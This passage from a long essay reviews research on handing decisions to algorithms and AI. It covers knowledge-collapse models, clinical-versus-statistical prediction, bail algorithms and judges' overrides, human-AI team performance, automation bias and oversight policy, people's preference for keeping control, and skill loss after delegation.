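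Uncertainty may not settle at 1.28, however, because people make less effort when general knowledge declines. In the model, an estimate is good enough if it is within one unit of the truth. When uncertainty rises from 1 to 1.28, the chance that the community's estimate is good enough falls from 68 to 62 per cent. Studying one's own case is then worth about 9 per cent less, because it is useful only in combination with general knowledge. The drop in effort depends on people's elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly they respond to a change in the reward. They would cut their effort by up to 9 per cent with an elasticity of 1, and by up to 37 per cent with an elasticity of 5.

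Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, except in the limiting case of infinitely accurate AI, general knowledge can disappear completely only if this elasticity is above 4. When the community has very little general knowledge, halving its precision (1/V) reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 6, people's actual effort falls to an eighth, so the decline continues. If it is 2, effort falls only to a half, and knowledge recovers.

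| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI's advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any finite level | Settles above zero, but at a lower level the more accurate the advice |
| Above 4 | Below a critical level | Stays high if the community starts with enough of it, and otherwise disappears |
| Above 4 | Above the critical level | Disappears wherever the community starts |

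More accurate AI advice can leave people worse off even if general knowledge never disappears. At first they gain more from better advice than they lose in general knowledge, but beyond some point the loss is greater. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator could suspend AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently limit how accurate the advice can be. This would be hard to justify to a patient whose illness the unrestricted AI would have diagnosed correctly. Helping people share what they have learned is a more attractive policy, because in their model it always makes the community better off.

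The model is also relevant to the objection that AI gathers knowledge better than people do. In one extension, more accurate AI pools the findings of more people, and the number grows in proportion to e^(ητ), where τ is the AI's accuracy and η measures how strongly pooling responds to it. General knowledge still falls towards zero as accuracy increases, provided η is less than half the elasticity of effort, because pooling is of little use once people have stopped finding things out. With an elasticity of 5, this condition holds whenever one more unit of accuracy multiplies the number of people whose findings are pooled by less than about twelve.

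In another extension, AI can add to general knowledge, as it already does in games and formal proofs, where software can check new results. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but better advice about individual cases still reduces it.

Acemoglu and colleagues' model is purely theoretical, and they do not estimate the elasticity on which its most dramatic result depends. An elasticity of 4 means that a 10 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. That seems too high for doctors, who must complete years of training whatever AI can do, but more plausible for someone deciding whether to read up on pensions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that professional norms, curiosity and institutional obligations can sustain effort and make collapse unlikely.

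In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model assumes everyone in a given period is identical and generations do not overlap. It therefore has no experienced people who teach the young, and Robbins thinks including them would change its main results. Teachers could slow the decline, but they eventually retire, and only pupils who have had enough practice themselves can replace them.

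*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* presents a different model, which concerns the variety of what people know. Language models tend to produce typical answers, so people who rely on them because they are cheap may come to know fewer unusual ideas. But people can seek out those ideas if they think it worthwhile.

Some evidence supports the first step in Acemoglu and colleagues' argument. They cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to generative AI for help. The decline does not show that programmers as a group know less, and *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* still treats the loss of shared knowledge as speculative.

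### The comparison with calculators

People have given up skills before. Many adults are out of practice at long division, and calculators do not seem to have done them much harm. Hayek himself approvingly quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that civilisation advances as the number of important things people can do without thinking increases.

The collective model helps explain why calculators are a special case. The rules of arithmetic do not change, so D is zero and nothing is lost when people stop practising. Calculators also do not depend on their users to discover new arithmetic. But in medicine and elderly care, treatments, illnesses and nursing homes all change, so somebody has to keep finding out about them.

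A sum also has the same right answer whoever asks, but a person using a calculator still has to know which sum to do and notice if 12 × 30 comes out as 36,000. The comparison with a calculator therefore gives good reason to let a program add up the woman's weighted ratings, but little reason to let one decide how much her independence should count, since she may need experience of different ways of living to know that herself.

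### Contesting a decision and taking it back

Yang's account of responsibility lists what someone must know about an action, including what she is doing, to whom, by what means, with what result and, according to some philosophers, what the alternatives are. Someone contesting a decision needs similar information. The woman's advocate has to know that a program recommended the nursing home, what assumptions about the woman it used, how the move would affect her and where else she could live. As Vaassen argued, it also helps to know what would change the outcome. Above all, the advocate needs to know the woman well enough to see where the file is wrong.

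Taking back a decision altogether requires much more. The council would need staff who can assess an old person's needs and have visited the homes recently enough to know what they are like. It would also need its own copies of the records, in case the program's vendor withdrew access. The alternatives, such as the sheltered flats, would still have to exist.

Staff could keep in practice by placing some people without the program, but those people might be worse off. Suppose again that the program places 5 people in every 100 in an unsuitable home and social workers misplace 8. If social workers handled one case in ten, about 3 more people in every 1,000 would end up somewhere unsuitable. It would be safer for social workers to study each case and write down their own choice before seeing the program's. This would take more time, but they would keep practising, and any disagreement would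 give the council a reason to look at the case again before anyone moved.

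## Studies comparing human, statistical and combined judgement

Researchers have compared experts with formulas on real cases since the mid-twentieth century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well as the experts.

### Experts and formulas

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of turning information about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed rule such as an equation produces the forecast, so the same information always gives the same answer. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he selected them, that compared the two methods on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more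 accurate.

These studies compare ways of combining information after it has been collected. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings among the data an equation can use. A social worker could therefore visit an elderly woman and rate how well she manages the stairs, and a formula could then combine that rating with other data.

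*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate than clinicians in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent, and the two were about level in the rest. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. A summary in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* puts the share of studies in which clinicians did better at no more than 5 per cent, slightly below the lowest figure in the meta-analysis.

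An advantage of 10 per cent is modest, and formulas often only matched human judgement. But matching it is still a good result for a formula that costs almost nothing to apply.

Meehl gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. Experts who are free to overrule a formula can use this kind of knowledge, but they have to distinguish genuine exceptions from cases that only feel exceptional.

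### Bail and the missing outcomes

American bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what each defendant would do if released. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and several colleagues published a study of these decisions, using data on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict from each defendant's record and current charge who would fail to appear in court. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent.

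Comparing the algorithm with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They may have been worse risks than released defendants with similar records, because judges may have jailed some of them for reasons the records don't mention, such as agitation in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the more or less random assignment of cases to judges, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, remove the 10 rated riskiest by the algorithm, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss court, its selection was better than the strict judge's.

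This comparison can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, the researchers also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Their simulations suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These are estimates of what a court could gain by following the algorithm, which no court in the study had done.

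*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, by the economist Bo Cowgill, describes an experiment at a firm where an algorithm overruled experienced staff in randomly selected cases when they were choosing applicants to interview. The firm could therefore see how well some applicants performed whom its staff would have rejected. The algorithm's candidates did better than the staff's on nearly every measure of productivity. This is strong evidence about one firm, but the measures came from the employer and did not include what the applicants wanted from the job.

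### When judges overrule an algorithm

Judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation can usually ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm adds up points for factors such as a defendant's age and previous convictions and recommends release or detention. Release rates drop sharply at the score where the recommendation changes, which shows that the judges take it into account. But they frequently overrule it, both for defendants it rates as low-risk and for those it rates as high-risk. The officers who prepare reports for the judges advise an override in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

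Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because a judge might overrule the algorithm over policy, wanting to release more people than its designers did, rather than because she predicts badly. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they ask how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. If the defendants she released miss more court dates or are arrested again more often than those 80 would have, her overrides have made the decisions less accurate.

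Some of the algorithm's 80 would have been in jail, so outcomes are missing here too. The researchers again used the near-random assignment of cases, estimating how defendants with low scores would behave from what happened under judges who released almost all of them. Without this step, the data would be consistent with anything from none to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

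In a study of bail decisions, Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than random overrides would have. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar records, so the frequency of overrides is a poor guide to their quality. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental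 health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Other research that Angelova and colleagues cite has mixed results. Managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat mostly had no measurable justification. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense. Banning all overrides would stop the few judges whose overrides help as well as the many whose overrides do harm.

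### People and AI working together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) report a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The researchers compared the 370 results using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A g of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

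On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. If accuracy were all that mattered, it would usually have been better to use only the person or only the AI, whichever was more accurate.

Results varied widely around the average. Combinations performed 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but 0.46 better than the people alone when the people were better. They lost 0.27 on tasks in which participants chose from a fixed set of answers and gained 0.19 on tasks in which participants created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Creative work may suit combinations because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine. In nearly all the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole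 decision, and the person had the final say.

Two tasks from the same series of experiments show how ability affects the outcome. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who saw the AI's answers got four fewer per hundred right than the AI alone on the hotel reviews, but 17 more on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Telling participants how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanation, made no significant difference on average.

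The comparison sets the standard for the combinations slightly too high, because researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores, and part of a high score may be luck. This effect is small in large experiments and seems unlikely to account for a loss as large as 0.54.

These experiments mostly predate modern chatbots, so results from a 2021 bird classifier, for example, may not settle how people should work with current AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) tests whether the pattern has lasted. It covers only generative AI and draws on an almost entirely new set of 420 papers.

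| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The newer experiments show the same pattern. The loss looks larger in them, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so it may not have grown. People again gained most from AI when it was better than they were, especially on decision tasks. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This is useful new evidence, because the earlier meta-analysis found only three experiments that planned such a division in advance, but the papers with a division of labour may also differ in other ways. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people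 alone, unlike in 2024.

The newer result also has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI working alone, and those that do may not be typical. The studies had to pass peer review, which takes time, so many probably tested models weaker than the best ones of October 2026. Results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

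Better models will not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI makes 27 mistakes in 100 cases, she fixes about 22 and spoils about 4 correct answers, which is a large improvement. If it makes only 5 mistakes, she fixes 4 and spoils nearly 5, so the AI would do slightly better without her. To remain useful as the AI improves, she has to overrule fewer of its correct answers.

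### Undue reliance and rules on oversight

People overseeing an algorithm can fail by ignoring good advice or by accepting bad advice. The second failure is often called automation bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a program that helped pathologists distinguish types of liver cancer. The pathologists' accuracy rose when the program was right and fell when it was wrong, although a human check was supposed to help in the cases where it was wrong.

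People may also accept the same kind of advice for some groups and not others. In another experiment that the checklist describes, judges read short accounts of imaginary defendants, some of which included an estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. Seeing the estimate lowered the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent for relatively poor ones. Testing the algorithm alone could not have revealed this difference, because it arose from how the judges used the estimate.

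Advice can also change decisions by changing who gets the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear if a defendant they release on a recommendation commits a crime. The recommendation may therefore change a judge's decision without giving the judge any new information.

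Effects this large do not seem typical of whole court systems. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that AI tools have had modest or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Courts may therefore get little of the benefit that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated, because judges still make the decisions.

Many laws nevertheless rely on a human overseer to prevent harm. Ben Green, a specialist in algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). His argument has two steps:

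1. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. They defer to algorithms too much, and when they do overrule them, they often choose the wrong cases.
2. Oversight rules therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without correcting the faults. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human reviewer, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame her.

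In Eric Loomis's case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied partly on judges' freedom to disregard COMPAS scores. That freedom protects a defendant only if judges can tell when a score is wrong, which is hard when the formula is secret. Working conditions make this harder. In *Green*, a university news article, Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers often have many cases to review and little time.

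Green proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain why it is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. This would expose ineffective oversight before anyone relied on it. But the evidence would be hard to obtain in advance, since Angelova and colleagues needed several years of court records to determine which judges' overrides helped.

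Green's first step is also too strong as a general claim. Some overseers improve on an algorithm, as a tenth of the bail judges did, and participants corrected most of the AI's mistakes in identifying birds. The evidence supports testing overseers and designing their work better, as well as abandoning oversight where it fails. An overseer may also be there to listen to the person concerned or to answer for the decision. An agency cannot judge from measures of accuracy whether she does those things well, although a reviewer who approves everything probably does not.

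### What a study of accuracy leaves open

Every comparison in these studies requires a correct answer that somebody fixed beforehand, such as whether a review is fake or whether a defendant comes to court. Without one, the researchers could not say whether the algorithm or the person had done better.

The bail study's estimates leave courts to choose between reducing missed appearances and jailing fewer people. Suppose judges jail 300 of every 1,000 defendants, and 100 of the 700 they release fail to appear. Using the study's largest estimates, a court that followed the algorithm could keep jailing 300 people and reduce the number who fail to appear to about 75, or it could jail only about 174 people and still have 100 fail to appear. The algorithm ranks defendants in the same order either way. Its accuracy does not determine whether 25 fewer missed appearances are worth more than 126 fewer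 people in jail. Even a perfect forecast of each defendant's behaviour would not settle how many missed appearances justify jailing one person.

Someone also had to choose which outcome to predict. In the New York estimates, "crime" mainly means failing to appear in court, because state law allowed judges to consider only that risk. A voter told that an algorithm could cut crime by a quarter might think of assaults. Kleinberg and colleagues also tested other outcomes, including violent crime, and still found gains, so their result doesn't depend on one definition. But as with COMPAS, the records show arrests rather than offences. Research cited in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests that the difference between the two is not random, so an algorithm could outperform judges partly by learning whom the police tend to arrest.

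Bail suits this kind of study unusually well because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied gives judges a single aim, to prevent misconduct before trial. They point out that judges may have several aims when sentencing, which makes the effect of their discretion much harder to measure. If a judge gives a short sentence to a man likely to reoffend, a score based on reoffending would count it as the same mistake whether she predicted his behaviour badly or predicted it well and thought he deserved mercy.

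*Judging facts, judging norms* describes a problem in training AI to judge people. In its experiments, some participants only recorded whether a picture showed features that a rule prohibited, while others decided whether the rule had been violated. The first group's answers implied more violations. A model trained on factual descriptions may therefore be harsher than the people whose judgement it is supposed to reproduce, even if it predicts the descriptions perfectly.

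Accuracy also does not establish who has the right to decide. But in the city whose bail decisions Angelova and colleagues studied, letting judges overrule the algorithm led to about 2.4 more cases of misconduct per 100 defendants released. Someone who values a human decision for its own sake can consider whether it justifies the additional misconduct, and whether choosing judges better could reduce it.

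For the elderly woman choosing where to live, people may not agree on which outcome to test against. A program trained to prevent falls might recommend the nursing home, while one trained on how satisfied residents say they are might recommend staying in her own home with visits. Each could predict its own target better than an experienced social worker could.

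## Experiments and surveys on keeping and delegating choices

The elderly woman might still want to choose her home herself, even if she expected a program to choose a better one. Economists have measured how much money people give up to keep control, and psychologists and pollsters have asked which decisions people would leave to machines.

### What people pay to keep control

Someone who refuses to delegate a decision may believe she will do better herself, or she may want to be in charge even if she ends up worse off. Her refusal looks the same either way, so an experimenter who wants to measure the desire for control has to find out whether she believes she will do better.

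In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between betting on their own quiz answers and betting on a partner's. A 2012 working-paper version describes the procedure. Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, looked at logic questions for 15 seconds each. Half the questions came from a quiz they would take later, and half from an anonymous partner's quiz. They estimated how likely they were to answer each of their own questions correctly, and how likely the partner was to answer each of his, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. Each participant then made ten choices between two bets, one that paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and one that paid $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly. The screen showed her two estimates but not the questions.

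Suppose she had put her own chance at 50 per cent and her partner's at 55 per cent. Betting on herself would be worth $10 on average, and betting on him $11. If she still bets on herself, she gives up an average of $1 by her own estimates. Overconfidence cannot explain this, because her estimates already include any overconfidence, and neither can her attitude to risk, because both bets pay $20 or nothing.

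Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of the choices, compared with the 56.4 per cent expected, given their estimates, if they had cared only about money. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control, but this premium varied widely. In the working paper, the most common premium was zero, a little over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to bet on their partner.

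People usually know more about their own abilities than a stranger's, and many dislike bets with uncertain odds. To test whether this explained the premium, Owens and colleagues gave some participants extra information, such as the partner's score on a practice quiz, but found little evidence that it reduced the premium. Another group saw the questions and chose without writing down any estimates, and they bet on themselves significantly more often. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the probabilities had made the others less willing to bet on themselves, which would mean that the true premium is larger. But because this group gave no estimates, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from overconfidence.

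A participant who bets on her partner gives up having her own performance determine what she earns, but she still chooses the bet herself. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied delegation, where someone else makes the choice. One participant, the principal, starts with the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort costs money but makes success more likely. She can keep this right or pass it to an agent whose interests differ somewhat from hers, and she states the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to delegate. At that minimum, she should find keeping the decision and delegating it equally attractive.

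Keeping control and delegating each amount to a lottery with known prizes and probabilities. In the second part of the experiment, the principal stated the sure sum she would accept in place of each of the same two lotteries, with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about the results would value them equally. On average, participants valued the delegation lottery about 17 per cent more highly. So if keeping control gave a principal a lottery worth 100 points to her, she typically delegated only in return for one worth about 117. Miscalculating the minimum could also produce a gap, but careless mistakes should go in both directions, and the large majority of participants valued the decision right for its own sake.

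Both experiments used small sums of money, and participants who gave up a decision gave it to another person. The results show that many people will pay something to stay in charge, but not whether they would pay more to keep a decision from a machine than from another person.

### Moral decisions by machines

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), asked people in the United States and Canada about life-and-death decisions. They recruited participants, usually about 240 per study, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about either a human or a machine decision-maker and rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. Bigman and Gray combined the three ratings into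 a single score, with higher scores meaning that the participant found it more acceptable for that decision-maker to decide.

| Decision | Result in the story | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | It misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
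| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could cure him but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants objected more to the machine even when it decided to operate and he recovered, so they were not simply assuming that it would get a worse result. In a version of the missile story where the strike succeeded, participants rated both decision-makers higher, but the gap between the ratings was about as wide.

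Some of the wording favoured the human. The missile story credited the colonel with a great capacity for compassion and called the computer "totally lacking" in it. When Bigman and Gray repeated the study without these descriptions, the gap fell only from 1.28 to 1.12. The parole study has a similar problem that is harder to dismiss. It compared a government supercomputer with a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and members of the community, so participants may partly have preferred a varied panel to a single decision-maker.

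Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to how people see machines' minds. Participants thought the machines less able than people to think and plan, and almost entirely unable to feel, and these perceptions statistically accounted for much of the difference in ratings. A later study weakens the case that the perceptions cause the aversion. In that study, one version of the medical computer spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions. Participants thought it somewhat more capable of feeling than a version with a flat voice, but their ratings of whether each should decide hardly differed (2.43 and 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine may also unsettle people, which would cancel out any gain.

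Participants were more willing to let the computer advise than decide. When 100 of them chose who should decide about the boy's surgery, 64 picked the doctor after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 picked the doctor alone, and 4 picked the computer.

The effect of expertise depended on how Bigman and Gray asked about it. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent chose it. Other participants read about only one decision-maker and rated whether it should be allowed to decide. For them, a success rate of 95 per cent did not significantly raise the rating of either the computer or the human doctor, although they had all read that doctors average 75 per cent. People seem to treat whether a decision-maker may decide and which of two they would pick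 as different questions. A researcher who asked only the first would report a persistent aversion to machines making these decisions, while one who asked only the second would report that most people accept a machine that is clearly better.

### Newer experiments on advice and delegation

Later experiments with different stories have found a similar preference for people. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, about crashes in which someone must sacrifice either a pedestrian or the driver. In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants on AI systems that advise people about ethical decisions. Participants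 expected these systems to be more utilitarian, meaning readier to harm one person for the benefit of several, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers. According to the University of Kent's summary of this research, *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, people were averse to AI advisers even when a human gave identical advice.

Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, reports on an experiment in which participants often rated AI answers to moral questions as more virtuous and trustworthy than human ones. They did not yet know that a machine had written some of the answers. People who object to AI moral advice therefore seem to be objecting at least partly to its source.

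The strongest challenge to Bigman and Gray's conclusion comes from *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), which reports two experiments with a total of 5,639 participants. Participants faced a real moral decision about a donation, which they could make themselves or delegate, some to an AI and others to another person. Those who could delegate to an AI were more willing to do so than those who could delegate to a person. Delegating also made participants feel less responsible.

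That last finding suggests why the results need not contradict each other. Bigman and Gray asked people to judge someone else's arrangement, whereas Hüholt and Szech let participants hand off a choice of their own. A participant may let an AI decide about a donation because she finds the choice uncomfortable, without thinking that the AI will choose well, and she might still be appalled by a doctor who avoided a hard decision about a child in the same way.

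People can also keep a decision for themselves and still reach the AI's conclusion. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas in which AI recommendations that came with reasons influenced moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people did. Recommendations without reasons had less influence. Participants appear to have worked the AI's arguments into their own thinking, which may be good or bad depending on the arguments. Either way, their insistence on deciding for themselves would not show how much the AI had contributed.

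Outside ethics, a small amount of control may be enough to overcome people's reluctance. In 2015, the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes their follow-up research, in which participants rejected algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have a small effect on the result. A council might therefore persuade people to use a good program by letting them adjust its recommendations slightly. But a less scrupulous council could give the woman a slider that barely changes the ranking, which might make her feel in charge while the program still determined where she lived.

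### Skills after delegation

People who hand over a task may later become worse at doing it themselves. The evidence is recent, and two of the best-known studies differ considerably in what they can prove.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* compared how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies performed without AI.

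If the fall reflects a loss of skill or attention, it is serious, because about 6 more patients in every 100 would have left with an undetected adenoma. But the study was observational and did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been busier, because the centres carried out another 734 colonoscopies with AI, which took their total from 795 to 1,382. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, which is also lower than their earlier rate without it and is a reason to suspect that something besides skill had changed.

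Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have concentrated less once they were used to assistance. That would harm patients just as much, but a hospital could probably reverse it more easily.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish secondary school, with nearly a thousand pupils in total, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. The pupils then took an exam without AI.

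| Help during practice | Practice marks compared with the textbook group | Exam marks compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | – | – |
| A chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| A tutor that gave hints based on teachers' advice and held back the answers | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Classes were randomly assigned to each kind of help, so differences between the pupils are unlikely to explain the results. The ordinary chatbot apparently reduced what pupils learned, probably because many of them asked it for the answers. The tutor prevented this harm and raised practice marks much more than the chatbot did, but neither tool's gain carried over to the exam. A teacher who looked only at practice marks would have judged both tools very successful.

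The experiment took place at one school, and pupils sat the exam soon after the practice, so it does not show how they would do after a year. The pupils were also still learning a skill, whereas the Polish doctors already had one. On whether delegation weakens judgement, the school experiment provides stronger evidence of cause, while the colonoscopy study is a closer parallel to professional work. Neither study measured moral judgement or the self-knowledge that people gain by living with their choices.

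### What people say in workshops and polls

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants considered imaginary organisations choosing among three AI systems to diagnose strokes, screen job applicants, score borrowers or help the police. The systems differed mainly in how much accuracy they lost in exchange for an explanation, a right of appeal or human oversight. The participants had not been refused anything by the systems they discussed.

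In a study by Woodruff and colleagues, participants thought AI applied rigid criteria and handled mechanical tasks well but was largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They valued human decision-makers' ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system, which the researchers call "negotiability". This flexibility can change an outcome in a way that explaining the rules cannot. For example, a housing officer might keep a woman's flat open for an extra fortnight because her daughter is coming home to help her decide.

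When decisions are negotiable, an officer who bends the rules for people who plead well will do less for those who are shy or don't speak the language, and the people who benefit may not notice. The workshops also took place three years before ChatGPT appeared. A current chatbot can discuss someone's circumstances at length, although an organisation would still have to give it permission to make exceptions.

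Group discussions with sixty people can show how people reason about these systems but not how common each opinion is. Woodruff and colleagues do not report how participants voted, because the procedure varied between workshops, and they had exaggerated some of the trade-offs to encourage discussion. They also mention an earlier British project in which members of the public heard evidence and weighed accuracy against explanations. Participants in that project put accuracy first in health care but not in the other situations they considered.

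Polls reach many more people than experiments but ask simpler questions. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. It asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About three-quarters wanted it to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about two-thirds in developing new medicines. However, about two-thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three-quarters wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. About six in ten said they would like more control over the use of AI in their lives.

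"A role" could mean anything from looking up a fact to making the final decision. Pew had drawn this distinction more clearly in December 2022, when it asked 11,004 American adults about AI in hiring. Seventy-one per cent opposed letting AI make the final decision and 7 per cent favoured it. Fewer opposed letting AI review applications, with 41 per cent against and 28 per cent in favour. These results resemble Bigman and Gray's findings on surgery, where most participants wanted the computer's advice but very few wanted it to decide.

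### Whether people act on their stated attitudes

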